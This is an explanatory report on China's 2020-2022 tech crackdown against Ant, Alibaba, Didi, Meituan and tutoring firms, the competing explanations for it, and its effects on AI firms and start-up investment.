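# What abrupt state crackdowns on tech firms do to AI development and safety

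## China's platform crackdown, 2020 to 2022

Between November 2020 and late 2022, the Chinese state moved against the country's largest internet companies with fines, investigations, halted share listings and new rules. This wave, which became known as the tech crackdown or platform crackdown, hit online shopping, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and private tutoring. It also reached artificial intelligence, because several of the companies ran China's leading AI laboratories. Few governments have acted so suddenly against the firms that build their AI, so the episode is one of the main sources of evidence on how such crackdowns affect firms' finances, research and safety work.

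The companies' existing businesses led them into AI. Internet platforms make money by connecting people, such as buyers with sellers or drivers with passengers, and they record what those people do. Machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples, needs such records in bulk. Alibaba had them from online retail, Tencent from messaging and games, and Baidu from web search. Each company also owned many services and could pool their data, a structure that Jia, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence at Chinese Digital Platform Giants*, regard as a catalyst for the companies' AI work. Baidu opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, then four more labs and a self-driving programme. Alibaba started a data science institute in 2014 and used its research in a cloud computing business and a traffic-management system for cities. Tencent had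 several labs compete with one another and went into medical imaging.

ByteDance used AI from early on to choose stories for each reader of its core product, the news app Toutiao. The AI Lab it set up in 2016 also helped build Douyin, the Chinese sister of TikTok, according to Song's *ByteDance's top AI scientist resigns amid TikTok's global setbacks*. Didi, the ride-hailing company that bought Uber's Chinese business in 2016, had moved into autonomous driving by about 2018, according to MacroPolo's directory of Chinese AI firms, *The Companies*.

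Before the crackdown, Beijing encouraged private firms to develop AI, including Alibaba, which became the most prominent target in 2020. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology picked four private firms for a "National AI Team" and gave each a field: autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlyTek. In return for building open platforms that smaller firms could use, they got official backing and access to public resources such as city infrastructure and medical data, as DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes.

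### From Ant to Meituan

Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on Thursday 5 November 2020. It would have raised about $35 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, Fortune (2020) reported. On Monday 2 November, the central bank and three other financial regulators (listed in China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended*) summoned Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, and Ant's chairman and chief executive. The next day the Shanghai exchange stopped the listing there, and Ant suspended the one in Hong Kong.

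The Shanghai Stock Exchange's one-page *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the previous day's summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology, because of which Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing. Regulators published draft rules for online microlenders that same week, according to BOFIT (2020), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Both grounds for the suspension therefore came from the state's own actions. There was also a real case for the suspension. The securities regulator maintained that the new environment could change Ant's business structure and how it made a profit, according to Shi (2020), in *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse*. Ant would now face limits on capital and leverage like those on banks, and anyone buying its shares on the Thursday would have paid a price set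 before that was known.

A week after the halt, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces antitrust law, published draft Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Platform Economy. The final version took effect on 7 February 2021. These Platform Guidelines explain how the existing Anti-Monopoly Law applies online. They cover conduct such as selling below cost, refusing to deal, treating similar customers differently and tying one product to another, according to Yicai Global's *China Finalizes Antitrust Rules for Internet Firms*. On 14 December 2020, before the guidelines were final, SAMR fined an Alibaba investment arm, the Tencent-backed publisher China Literature and a parcel-locker company 500,000 yuan each, about $77,000, for failing to report past share purchases. The fines were small for these companies, but SAMR had long left such unreported deals alone.

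Ten days later SAMR officials raided Alibaba. The case concerned "choose one of two", a practice in which Alibaba barred merchants from selling on rival sites. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined the company 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), a record for Chinese antitrust and 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. It also sent Alibaba a letter of guidance with 16 further demands, many of which went well beyond the offence. Alibaba had to use neutral search and ranking algorithms, open its data and payment systems further to other companies, and send the regulator a compliance report every year for three years.

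Most importantly for AI developers, SAMR treated Alibaba's technology as evidence that the company dominated its market. *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, a translation of the documents by the newsletter Pekingnology, shows that the regulator cited the company's algorithms, its computing power, its position as the country's largest public cloud provider and its "advanced artificial intelligence technology". A government ministry had enlisted these same capabilities in 2017.

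On 13 April, SAMR and other agencies summoned 34 internet companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, and gave them a month to correct their practices. Each had to publish a pledge of compliance within the week, according to *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021), an account of the case by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, announced a cybersecurity review of the company, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the Didi app. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each.

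In *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case*, Webster (2022) translates a CAC official's account of the findings. The official said Didi had collected 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data without good reason and had stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers unencrypted. The official also made the more serious charge that Didi's handling of data had seriously affected national security, but gave no details because the matter was secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check that charge or how much it added to the fine.

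On 24 July 2021, three weeks after the CAC opened the Didi review, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, forbade companies that tutor schoolchildren in core subjects to make a profit. They also barred these companies from raising foreign capital and from teaching the syllabus at weekends and in holidays. The order ended the commercial model of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

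Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, received a lighter penalty. SAMR opened a case against it in April 2021 for forcing restaurants into exclusive contracts, and on 8 October fined it 3.442 billion yuan ($533 million), 3% of its 2020 domestic sales, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet giant Meituan fined over 3.4b yuan for monopoly conduct* (2021). The legal maximum was 10%. Caixin's *China Fines Meituan $533 Million to End Antitrust Probe* (2021) called the penalty relatively lenient and noted that it ended uncertainty that had weighed on the company's shares.

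Tencent never received a penalty of that size, but SAMR blocked its plan to merge two game-streaming sites in July 2021. That December, Tencent gave its own shareholders most of its stake in the online retailer JD.com. The shares were worth about $16 billion, and Tencent's holding fell from about 17% to 2.3%. No regulator had publicly ordered the transfer, and Tencent said JD.com could now finance itself. But the stake linked two of Alibaba's biggest rivals at a time when SAMR was pressing platforms to stop dividing the internet into closed camps, and that pressure very likely played a part.

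### The tools and who held them

The fines drew the headlines but probably did the least harm. SAMR imposed fines under antitrust law, the CAC imposed them under the data laws, and financial regulators fined Ant. Pekingnology doubted that a $2.8 billion fine would hurt Alibaba much, and its 4% rate was half the rate the American chip company Qualcomm had paid in 2015.

The veto over a listing cost far more. The Shanghai exchange and the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which oversees it, could stop Ant's listing at once without finding that Ant had broken a law. In mid-2021 no Chinese agency had a comparable veto over listings in New York. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gained one in February 2022, when new measures began to require platforms with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

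The CAC's own tool was removal from app stores. Existing customers could keep using Didi, but new ones could not join until January 2023, and its rivals could recruit freely for those eighteen months. Asked about future enforcement, the CAC official listed the available measures: talks with the company, orders to rectify, warnings, fines, suspension of business, closure of websites, takedowns and action against the people responsible. The official added that each case should serve as a warning to others.

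Of the crackdown's measures, forced restructuring interfered most with how a company was run. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, led the restructuring of Ant and told the company in December 2020 to "rectify" its business. Ant had to apply to become a financial holding company under the bank's supervision and to separate its consumer lending from the rest of its payment app. Two years later, regulators approved new capital for the lending unit, and an investment company owned by the city of Hangzhou became the unit's second-largest shareholder, according to TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023).

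The tutoring order banned a business model, which no single regulator could have done. It required the party leadership and the cabinet to act together, and the Ministry of Education to enforce the ban. No agency was formally responsible for the pressure on founders. Ma stayed out of public view from late October 2020 until January 2021. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his voting share fell from 53.46% to 6.2%, according to The Vibes' *Jack Ma to cede control of China's Ant Group*. Ant presented the change as a step towards a more stable corporate structure, and no agency published an order requiring it.

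The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, played little part in punishing tech firms. It steers industrial policy and investment, and since January 2021 it has also housed the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The dominant AI regulator in these years was the CAC, which began by managing online content and expanded into data, cybersecurity and, with its 2022 rules on recommendation systems, algorithms. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the NDRC gained influence over AI policy only after the crackdown, when growth became the priority again.

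### How much notice the firms had

The interval between the first formal step and the main blow varied from a day to almost half a year.

| Target | First formal step | Main blow | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Regulators' summons, 2 November 2020 | Halt to the listing, 3 November 2020 | 1 day |
| Didi | Cybersecurity review, 2 July 2021 | App-store removal, 4 July 2021 | 2 days |
| Tutoring firms | Approval of the policy by a party commission under Xi Jinping, 21 May 2021 | Ban on profit, 24 July 2021 | 9 weeks |
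| Alibaba | Raid, 24 December 2020 | Fine, 10 April 2021 | 15 weeks |
| Meituan | Opening of the case, April 2021 | Fine, 8 October 2021 | Over 5 months |

Antitrust law obliges SAMR to investigate, state its objections and offer a hearing, so the antitrust targets had months to prepare. Alibaba still received its fine only four days after the formal objections of 6 April, because it had waived its right to reply, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The whole investigation took under four months, compared with fifteen for Qualcomm. Alibaba had good reason to cooperate, since it could expect to deal with the same regulator for decades, and Slaughter and May's lawyers thought its cooperation might explain the moderate rate of the fine.

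Financial supervision and cybersecurity review had no such stages, and regulators in those areas acted within days. The securities regulator approved Ant's Shanghai listing on 21 October, and the exchange stopped it thirteen days later. Officials had been looking into Ant's lending since the middle of the year, so Ma almost certainly knew he was being watched, but nobody had told investors that the listing was in danger.

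Sources told Reuters (2022) that officials had urged Didi to delay its IPO until they had reviewed its data practices, and the CAC later accused the company of "feigning compliance". If these accounts are right, Didi's managers were warned and took the risk. Investors who bought shares on 30 June 2021 had only the prospectus's general statement that scrutiny might increase.

Two of the three laws that the CAC found Didi had breached, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, came into force in September and November 2021, after the review had begun. The CAC official treated the conduct as continuous from June 2015 to the day of the decision. Applying the newer laws probably had a large effect on the fine, since the Personal Information Protection Law permits fines of up to 5% of a firm's annual turnover, while the older Cybersecurity Law has no such percentage.

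The tutoring companies knew from May that a crackdown was coming, and their share prices had already fallen, but they did not expect it to ban them from making a profit.

### Easing, and the reconciliation of 2025

The policy began to shift in the spring of 2022, as the economy weakened. On 29 April the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, promised to finish the "special rectification" of platform companies and move to "normalised" supervision. Singer and Sheehan date the end of the crackdown to late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and Chinese leaders saw that their AI firms had fallen behind.

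The state closed its cases one at a time, often with another fine. Didi's came almost three months after the Politburo's promise. Ant's, of 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), came in July 2023. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) reported that the securities regulator announced at the same time that most of the outstanding problems in platform companies' financial business had been solved, and that its work would shift from "centralised rectification" to normalised supervision. By then Ma had given up control of Ant, no other shareholder had taken it over, and the company had said in January that it had no plans to list. Meanwhile, an amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force from August 2022, raised the maximum fine for an unreported deal that did not harm competition from 500,000 yuan to 5 million, and let SAMR fine companies up to 10% of annual sales if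 the deal did.

Official reconciliation came only in 2025. On 17 February Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, held a symposium for private entrepreneurs. The heads of leading technology companies attended, and Jack Ma sat in the front row. On 30 April the legislature passed a Private Economy Promotion Law, the first Chinese statute devoted to private business, which promises private firms equal treatment in the market and restricts arbitrary fines and charges by officials. Nye and Sun (2026) note in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that many took the law for a regulatory retreat. They read the symposium differently, because Xi also told the entrepreneurs that they "must unify thinking and action" with the party's view of the economy. The law repealed none of the powers that SAMR, the CAC and the financial regulators had used since 2020.

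## Why the state moved so suddenly

Regulators had known for years about much of the conduct they punished after November 2020. JD.com began complaining to the antitrust authorities about Alibaba's "choose one of two" practice in 2015. According to *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2021), officials responded under weaker laws, and companies treated the fines as a cost of doing business. Any explanation of the crackdown therefore has to cover its timing and breadth as well as its targets.

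The crackdown follows an old pattern in China that scholars call campaign-style enforcement, in which many agencies mobilise briefly and intensely against one target after a long lax period. The Communist Party developed the method in its revolutionary years, when it had no state institutions to carry out its policies, and has since used it against crime, corruption, pollution and risky finance. Campaigns overcome bureaucratic resistance quickly. But past ones tended to overshoot and then fade, and they deterred little in the long run because companies expected them to pass.

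### Zhang's model

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, wrote her paper while the crackdown was under way and developed it into a book, *High Wire* (2024). Her model has four players: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. The leaders hold the power, but they are generalists who depend on others for information and often learn of problems late. Zhang compares the resulting regulation to a controller with only two settings, very lax and very harsh.

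Regulators are lax when the government supports an industry. In 2015 the State Council launched Internet Plus, a plan to upgrade traditional industries with online technology. Zhang told The Wire China that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had first proposed it. From 2018 to 2020 the government's annual work reports called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms. The 2020 report came out in May, less than six months before Ant's listing was halted.

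Lobbying then keeps regulation weak. Tech companies let well-connected investors buy in early, so any official who acted against a company would also cost powerful people money. The companies also hired former regulators and funded academics who advise the ministries. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 took five years to write, and the final text dropped or weakened many of the duties that early drafts had placed on platforms. A draft rule for ride-hailing would have required companies to sign labour contracts with their drivers, but the final version allowed other kinds of contract.

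Bureaucratic inertia also delayed regulation. Officials' careers depend on their superiors, so regulators had little to gain from restraining an industry that the leaders praised. Many Chinese internet companies also used an offshore ownership structure to get around limits on foreign investment. No ministry wanted to review their deals, because a review might have implied that the structure was legal. Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority.

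Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched private lenders with borrowers, showed the harm that delayed regulation could do. The number of lending sites grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, while it remained unclear which agency was responsible for them. One site, Ezubao, was a Ponzi scheme that cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan and set off protests in 34 cities.

Bad news travels slowly up this hierarchy. Regulators have little reason to report problems that contradict the leaders' policy, and censorship makes public complaints harder to hear. Zhang (2022) writes that the Chinese public needs to "yelp to be heard". By the time the leaders pay attention, the problem often threatens financial or social stability, and they intervene themselves.

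In Ant's case the central bank gave the warning. It had been drafting tougher rules for financial technology companies since 2018, because it would have to deal with the consequences if one of them brought down a bank. Banks supplied about 98% of the money for the loans Ant arranged, so Ant earned income from the loans while others would bear the losses from defaults. Investors still valued it as a technology company, at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. A week later a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial businesses alike, which cleared the way for action against Ant.

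On 11 December the Politburo made stronger antitrust enforcement a priority, and the campaign spread from finance to the rest of the sector. Every agency now had reason to act, both to show loyalty and to expand its powers before a rival did. In January 2021 the central bank published draft payment rules that listed breaking up a dominant payment company as a remedy. The bank had no authority to enforce antitrust law, and that law did not allow break-ups for abuse of dominance.

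Courts could in principle have stopped such overreach, but Chinese companies rarely sue their regulators. Alibaba, for example, thanked SAMR for its record fine. In June 2021, by contrast, an American federal judge dismissed two government antitrust suits against Facebook. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*, Zhang described American policy towards Chinese technology as similarly volatile, because national security powers give the president wide discretion and the courts little say.

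According to the book, investors stay nervous after a campaign, which makes regulators timid. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules that it seems to have thought routine, and the market reacted so badly that, in Zhang's view, every agency learned to be extremely cautious. New problems can then build up unattended. *High Wire* (Yan, 2025), a review of the book, describes this as a cycle in which each intervention helps cause the next.

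The model fits Ant well, and it explains why SAMR's demands on Alibaba went so far beyond the offence. It fits the tutoring ban less well. That order came from the top leadership, so rivalry between agencies cannot be the main reason it was so drastic. Yan also finds the book diplomatic about Xi Jinping's personal role. If Xi planned much of the crackdown, the model's claim that leaders learn of problems late and then overreact is only partly right.

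The agencies also held back in some cases. The final Platform Guidelines of February 2021 were softer than the November draft, which would have let SAMR skip defining the market in difficult cases. In June 2021 regulators still seemed to put compliance before punishment, according to TechNode's *Making sense of China's big tech crackdown* (2021), though the Didi review and the tutoring order followed within weeks.

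A larger weakness of Zhang's model is its idea of a crisis. The Ezubao fraud was clearly a crisis, and so was the public anger after drivers for a Didi carpooling service murdered passengers. Each led to tighter rules for one kind of business. But Ant had not failed when regulators stopped its listing; they feared that it might. The model explains why the Chinese state tends to act late and then hard, but it cannot predict which event or fear will set off a campaign.

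### Singer and Sheehan's cycle

Singer and Sheehan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offer a model that tries to explain the timing of crackdowns. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is sound, and loosens it when it feels behind and growth is weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Economic growth | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Policy |
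|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Behind, but catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Platform crackdown, first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules, growth first |
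| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Weak economy | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Support for adoption, some new controls |

In the first period, Chinese start-ups' share of worldwide equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that stricter rules would not hold the technology back. That confidence ended when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Youth unemployment in China reached 21.3% the following June. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI were very strict, but the version it issued that July was much milder.

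The dates do not fit the model as neatly as the table suggests. Singer and Sheehan start the crackdown in early 2020, but the government was still promising tolerance that May. The campaign began that November, in a year when the economy grew by only 2.3%, and the 8.4% growth came afterwards. MacroPolo's *Is There a Method Behind China's Tech Crackdown Madness?* (2021) offers a better account of the economy's role, in which growth allowed the crackdown but did not cause it. It argues that Beijing had prepared to act for some time, that the trade war and the pandemic delayed it, and that the recovery gave it a window in which the economy could absorb the shock.

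The easing began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so a slowing economy must have been enough to start it. From 2017 to 2019, growth was healthy but Beijing felt behind in AI, and it left companies alone. Singer and Sheehan say that the two conditions moved together until 2025, but their own figures suggest that these had already diverged twice, and that Beijing was lenient both times. The evidence therefore fits a narrower rule, in which Beijing launches a broad crackdown only when growth is healthy and it feels confident about AI.

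That rule fits 2025 and 2026 reasonably well. DeepSeek's R1 model restored Beijing's confidence in January 2025, while venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter and local governments struggled with debt. The leadership encouraged companies and cities to adopt AI. It also tightened piecemeal, with labels for AI-generated content from September 2025, rules for companion chatbots in April 2026, and controls on founders, deals and models leaving the country. These measures were much narrower than the campaign of 2020 to 2022, but they show that Beijing can loosen and tighten at the same time. A model that places policy on one scale between growth and control cannot easily describe this.

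### What the leaders wanted

Neither model establishes the state's motives. In *High Wire*, Zhang describes two camps of observers. One sees a party extending its control over business, and the other sees a government catching up with abuses that Western governments also struggle to restrain.

The firms had committed real abuses. Meituan and its rival Ele.me used algorithms to set delivery deadlines so tight that riders had many traffic accidents, and most riders had no right to compensation for injuries at work. Ant used deceptive marketing to lure students into borrowing. The draft lending rules of November 2020 would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank, which directly addressed the risk in Ant's business. Zhang told The Wire China that the government had strong, legitimate reasons in every case.

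But these harms were long-standing, and the crackdown did little to fix one of them, weak competition. Zhang said the competitive landscape had hardly changed by 2024. In an interview published by The Strategist, she argued that the antitrust authorities should have stepped in much earlier, because by 2020 the largest companies had bought so much of the market that competition was very hard to restore.

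Another explanation is that Beijing wanted to move money and talent from consumer internet services into hard tech such as chips, new materials and energy. *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector* (Hofman, 2021) supports this view by quoting the China analyst Jude Blanchette, who said that Xi "doesn't care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster".

MacroPolo's data seem to support the idea that the state planned to redirect capital, but they do not prove it. Among the 500 most valuable private companies in China, MacroPolo found 238 technology firms, 62 of which had faced a fine, ban, forced restructuring or similar measure within the past year. Regulators had penalized 59 of the 93 software firms but only 3 of the 145 hardware firms, and larger firms were far more likely to be penalized. Antitrust enforcement alone would produce a similar pattern, because software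 platforms gain dominance through their networks of users, while car makers and chip designers mostly do not.

The hard-tech explanation also fits the campaign's first case badly. The securities regulator had fast-tracked Ant's listing on Shanghai's STAR market, which China created to bring technology companies home, because such a large listing would have boosted the market. Halting the listing hurt a market meant to finance Chinese technology. Officials probably came to value the shift towards hard tech during the campaign, and they encouraged it, but it is unlikely to have been why they began the campaign.

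Fear of rival centres of power better explains the treatment of Jack Ma. In an extract published by the Cheung Kong business school, Andrew Collier, author of *China's Technology War*, argues that the leadership feared the platforms' size and capital could make them a second centre of power, and that Ma's speech was a highly visible symbol of that threat. The Economist likewise took the crackdown to mean that powerful tech firms must defer to the party and their bosses should keep quiet. The crackdown's breadth also supports this explanation. Noahpinion's *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* notes that American antitrust cases against companies such as Microsoft and AT&T never took on so many industries at once. Still, the tutoring companies were hardly rivals to the party, and the state neither broke up nor nationalised Alibaba and Tencent.

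Barry Naughton, an economist, and Blanchette link the timing to the party congress of October 2022, and suggest that the campaign gave officials a chance "to demonstrate their loyalty and competence". But the campaign began to ease six months before the congress met, which counts against this explanation. Data and geopolitics matter more in Didi's case. The Lowy Institute points to Beijing's wish to keep American regulators away from Chinese companies' data and to build up its own stock markets.

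The evidence is strongest for financial risk as a motive, because the central bank's worries about Ant are on record from 2018. The political motives are mostly inferred from what the state did. A single motive is unlikely in a campaign like this, because once the leaders had signalled their approval, each agency could pursue its own aims, which it had held back for years.

### What a crackdown on AI firms would look like

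The accounts lead to different expectations about what would turn the state against AI companies, and which of them would suffer.

| Account | Likely trigger | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's model | An accident or scandal that threatens stability | The whole sector, as agencies compete to act |
| Singer and Sheehan's cycle | An economic recovery while Chinese AI stays strong | Large developers and public AI services |
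| Real harms | Evidence of injury, data misuse or monopoly | The companies responsible |
| Shift to hard tech | Too much capital in consumer apps | Entertainment and shopping services, not model or chip developers |
| Fear of rival power | A founder or company that acts independently of the party | The most prominent laboratories and their founders |

Zhang expected leniency to last, and *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) gives several reasons. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and is a major customer. Rivalry with the United States and a weak economy also discourage strict rules, and the technology's harms had not yet threatened stability. She told Hendrix that regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". She warns that a long delay can let a problem grow into an accident or even a disaster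 before the leaders grasp it.

Yeo, reviewing *High Wire* in Pacific Affairs, objects that nobody has yet identified the conditions under which Beijing would turn from lenient to harsh on AI. Yeo also doubts that a light American approach would restrain Beijing for long, because the CAC tightly controls online content and the state can intervene in companies through golden shares, which are small stakes with special rights.

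Since 2024 the CAC has also acted on AI without waiting for a disaster. According to the University of Cologne, the companion chatbot rules of April 2026 respond to users who had formed relationships with AI characters lasting months or years, and treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan presents such quick, targeted rules as the country's normal method. A state newspaper has reason to flatter the government, but independent research partly supports her. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's earlier AI rules to long debates among mid-level officials, academics, journalists and the platforms' own policy researchers.

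This routine helps prevent the build-up of unattended problems that Zhang's model requires for a crackdown, at least in services that the public uses. It covers much less of what happens inside laboratories, because the 2023 generative AI rules do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses only internally, as Zhang pointed out to The Wire China. Problems there could grow for years before top officials heard of them, as they did in peer-to-peer lending, so an accident inside a laboratory is one of the more likely ways for a sudden campaign against AI firms to begin.

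## What happened to investment

Investors may have responded to the crackdown by taking money out of China, moving it from some Chinese industries to others, or investing less altogether. Many accounts combine these into a single claim that the crackdown drove investors out of Chinese technology. The difference matters for AI because a start-up that builds warehouse robots gains when investors move money from shopping apps into robotics, but loses when foreign funds leave the country.

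Investment changed in three ways, at different times and for different reasons. In 2021 investors moved money between industries while total venture investment rose to a record. The total then fell steeply. Foreign money shrank over a longer period, from about 2018 to 2025, and the crackdown was only one of the causes.

### What shareholders lost

Share prices reacted first. SAMR announced its investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020, and over two trading sessions Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and JD.com lost nearly $200 billion in market value, according to The Standard's *Alibaba US price target cut to US285*. That figure also includes the effect of anything else that moved the market on those days. Economists try to isolate the effect of the news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return around the announcement, and attribute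 the difference between the actual and predicted returns to the news.

Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) used this method in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* and estimated that the December announcement lowered Alibaba's share price by 9% to 18% in Hong Kong and 8% to 14% in New York. When SAMR fined the company the following April, the shares rose by as much as 7% in Hong Kong and 9% in New York. Studies of fines in other countries typically find that shares fall. Khoo and colleagues argue that Alibaba's rose because investors had allowed for much worse outcomes in December, since China's Anti-Monopoly Law gives little guidance on which sales a fine should be based on or what should reduce it.

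The $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba was a small part of what its shareholders lost. It equaled 4.2% of the fall in the company's value around the two announcements and 1.8% of the fall over the whole investigation, which implies losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. The comparable share is 16% in the European Union and 13% in the United States. The larger loss estimate is less reliable because it includes the effects of other events that hurt Alibaba in those months, such as the restructuring of Ant. Part of the loss was also an intended result of the case. Khoo and colleagues compared Alibaba with a blend of similar companies and estimate that the investigation reduced its gross profit margins by 7% to 9%, as one would expect if the company had been earning extra profit by keeping merchants off rival sites.

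Investors seem to have seen Alibaba's rivals first as winners and then, once the fine had set a precedent, as possible targets. If they had thought SAMR was only opening up Alibaba's market, the rivals' shares should have risen. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that rivals gained when an investigation began, but that the shares of other leading platforms that used exclusive contracts fell when it ended. Khoo and colleagues found a mixed reaction among rivals in December and a clear fall for JD.com in April, even though JD.com had spent years complaining about Alibaba. SAMR opened its case against Meituan about two weeks after it fined Alibaba.

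Huang and colleagues ran the same analysis on American platforms and found that European and American antitrust actions had only minor effects on their share prices. *Regulating big tech in China*, a summary by co-author Zhao, attributes the difference to procedure. Cases in Europe and the United States take longer and their outcomes are less certain, so investors learn much less from the opening of a case there than in China.

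Antitrust cases explain only part of the wider slump. Zhao notes that an index of Chinese internet shares listed in the United States fell 52% between February 2021 and March 2022. That period also included the removal of Didi's app, the tutoring ban and growing American pressure on Chinese companies listed in New York.

### Fewer deals near the platforms

A crackdown lowers the market value of listed companies, and it may also prevent start-ups from forming if they cannot raise money. The most detailed evidence on start-ups comes from *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), which tests the common argument that restraining large companies makes room for new ones. The paper uses data on 168 industries from the year before the Platform Guidelines took effect in February 2021 and the year after.

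Of these industries, 41 were closely exposed to six platform companies: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com. According to *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, an earlier draft of the paper, an industry counted as exposed if it was a platform's core business, if a platform's subsidiary worked in it, or if a platform had invested in one of its largest companies. The 41 include online shopping, games, payments, logistics software, fitness apps and school tutoring. The other 127 were the comparison group.

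An invented example shows how the method, difference-in-differences, works. Suppose that food-delivery start-ups receive 10 investments a month before a new rule and 9 after it, while battery start-ups, which the rule does not cover, go from 10 to 13. The method assumes that without the rule, food delivery would also have risen to 13. It therefore estimates that the rule reduced investments in food delivery by 4 a month, or about 31%, although the observed drop was only 1.

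That estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown in parallel and the rule did not affect batteries. Suppose each group would have had 11 deals a month without the rule, and the rule led investors to switch two of them from food delivery to batteries. Food delivery then loses two deals a month, and the total stays at 22. The method still gives four, because it counts each deal that moved twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

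Measured this way, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. These figures exclude the platforms' own investments, so they show how other investors behaved. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong and colleagues' summary of the study, reports that seed and other early rounds accounted for most of the decline. The new firms were less likely to copy the platforms' business models.

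Early investors had good reason to be the most cautious. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, which it does by selling its stakes, often to a larger company. The guidelines made it harder for Alibaba or Tencent to buy start-ups, and founders of platform-like companies now had to wonder what regulators would allow their companies to do once they grew. The platforms were also cutting back their own investments, which the 22.66% does not capture. ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department in January 2022.

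Rong and colleagues saw no sign that investors had simply moved their money abroad. The averages in their draft show where it went instead.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before the guidelines | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
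| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

The fall in investments in the exposed industries was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gap between the exposed industries and the others comes from a rise in the others, and the number of investments across all 168 industries grew by about a quarter. Investors therefore did not abandon Chinese start-ups in the first year of the crackdown. They made their additional investments in other industries, and if some of these would otherwise have gone to the exposed industries, the estimate of 22.66% overstates the loss. The number of new firms, however, fell in both groups.

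The draft's headline figures, 26.73% and 18.72%, differ from those in the published paper mostly because the draft reports logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. Converted properly, the coefficients give about 23% and 17%, close to the published results.

Rong and colleagues left out 16 industries that the state favoured under Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covers chips, robots, electric cars and new materials. Leaving them out could hide where money went if Beijing was steering it towards such industries. When they put the 16 back, the gap in investments narrowed slightly, from about 23% to 21%. It should have widened if investors had rushed into the favoured industries in particular. In the first year, at least, the money seems to have spread across many industries.

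The tutoring ban of July 2021 explains little of the fall in investments. Excluding the six education industries still leaves a gap in investments of about 22%, although it shrinks the gap in new firms from 17% to under 14%. The data laws of autumn 2021 cannot be the main cause either. Rong and colleagues found a larger gap in investments, about 28%, when they used only the six months on each side of the guidelines, a period that ended in July.

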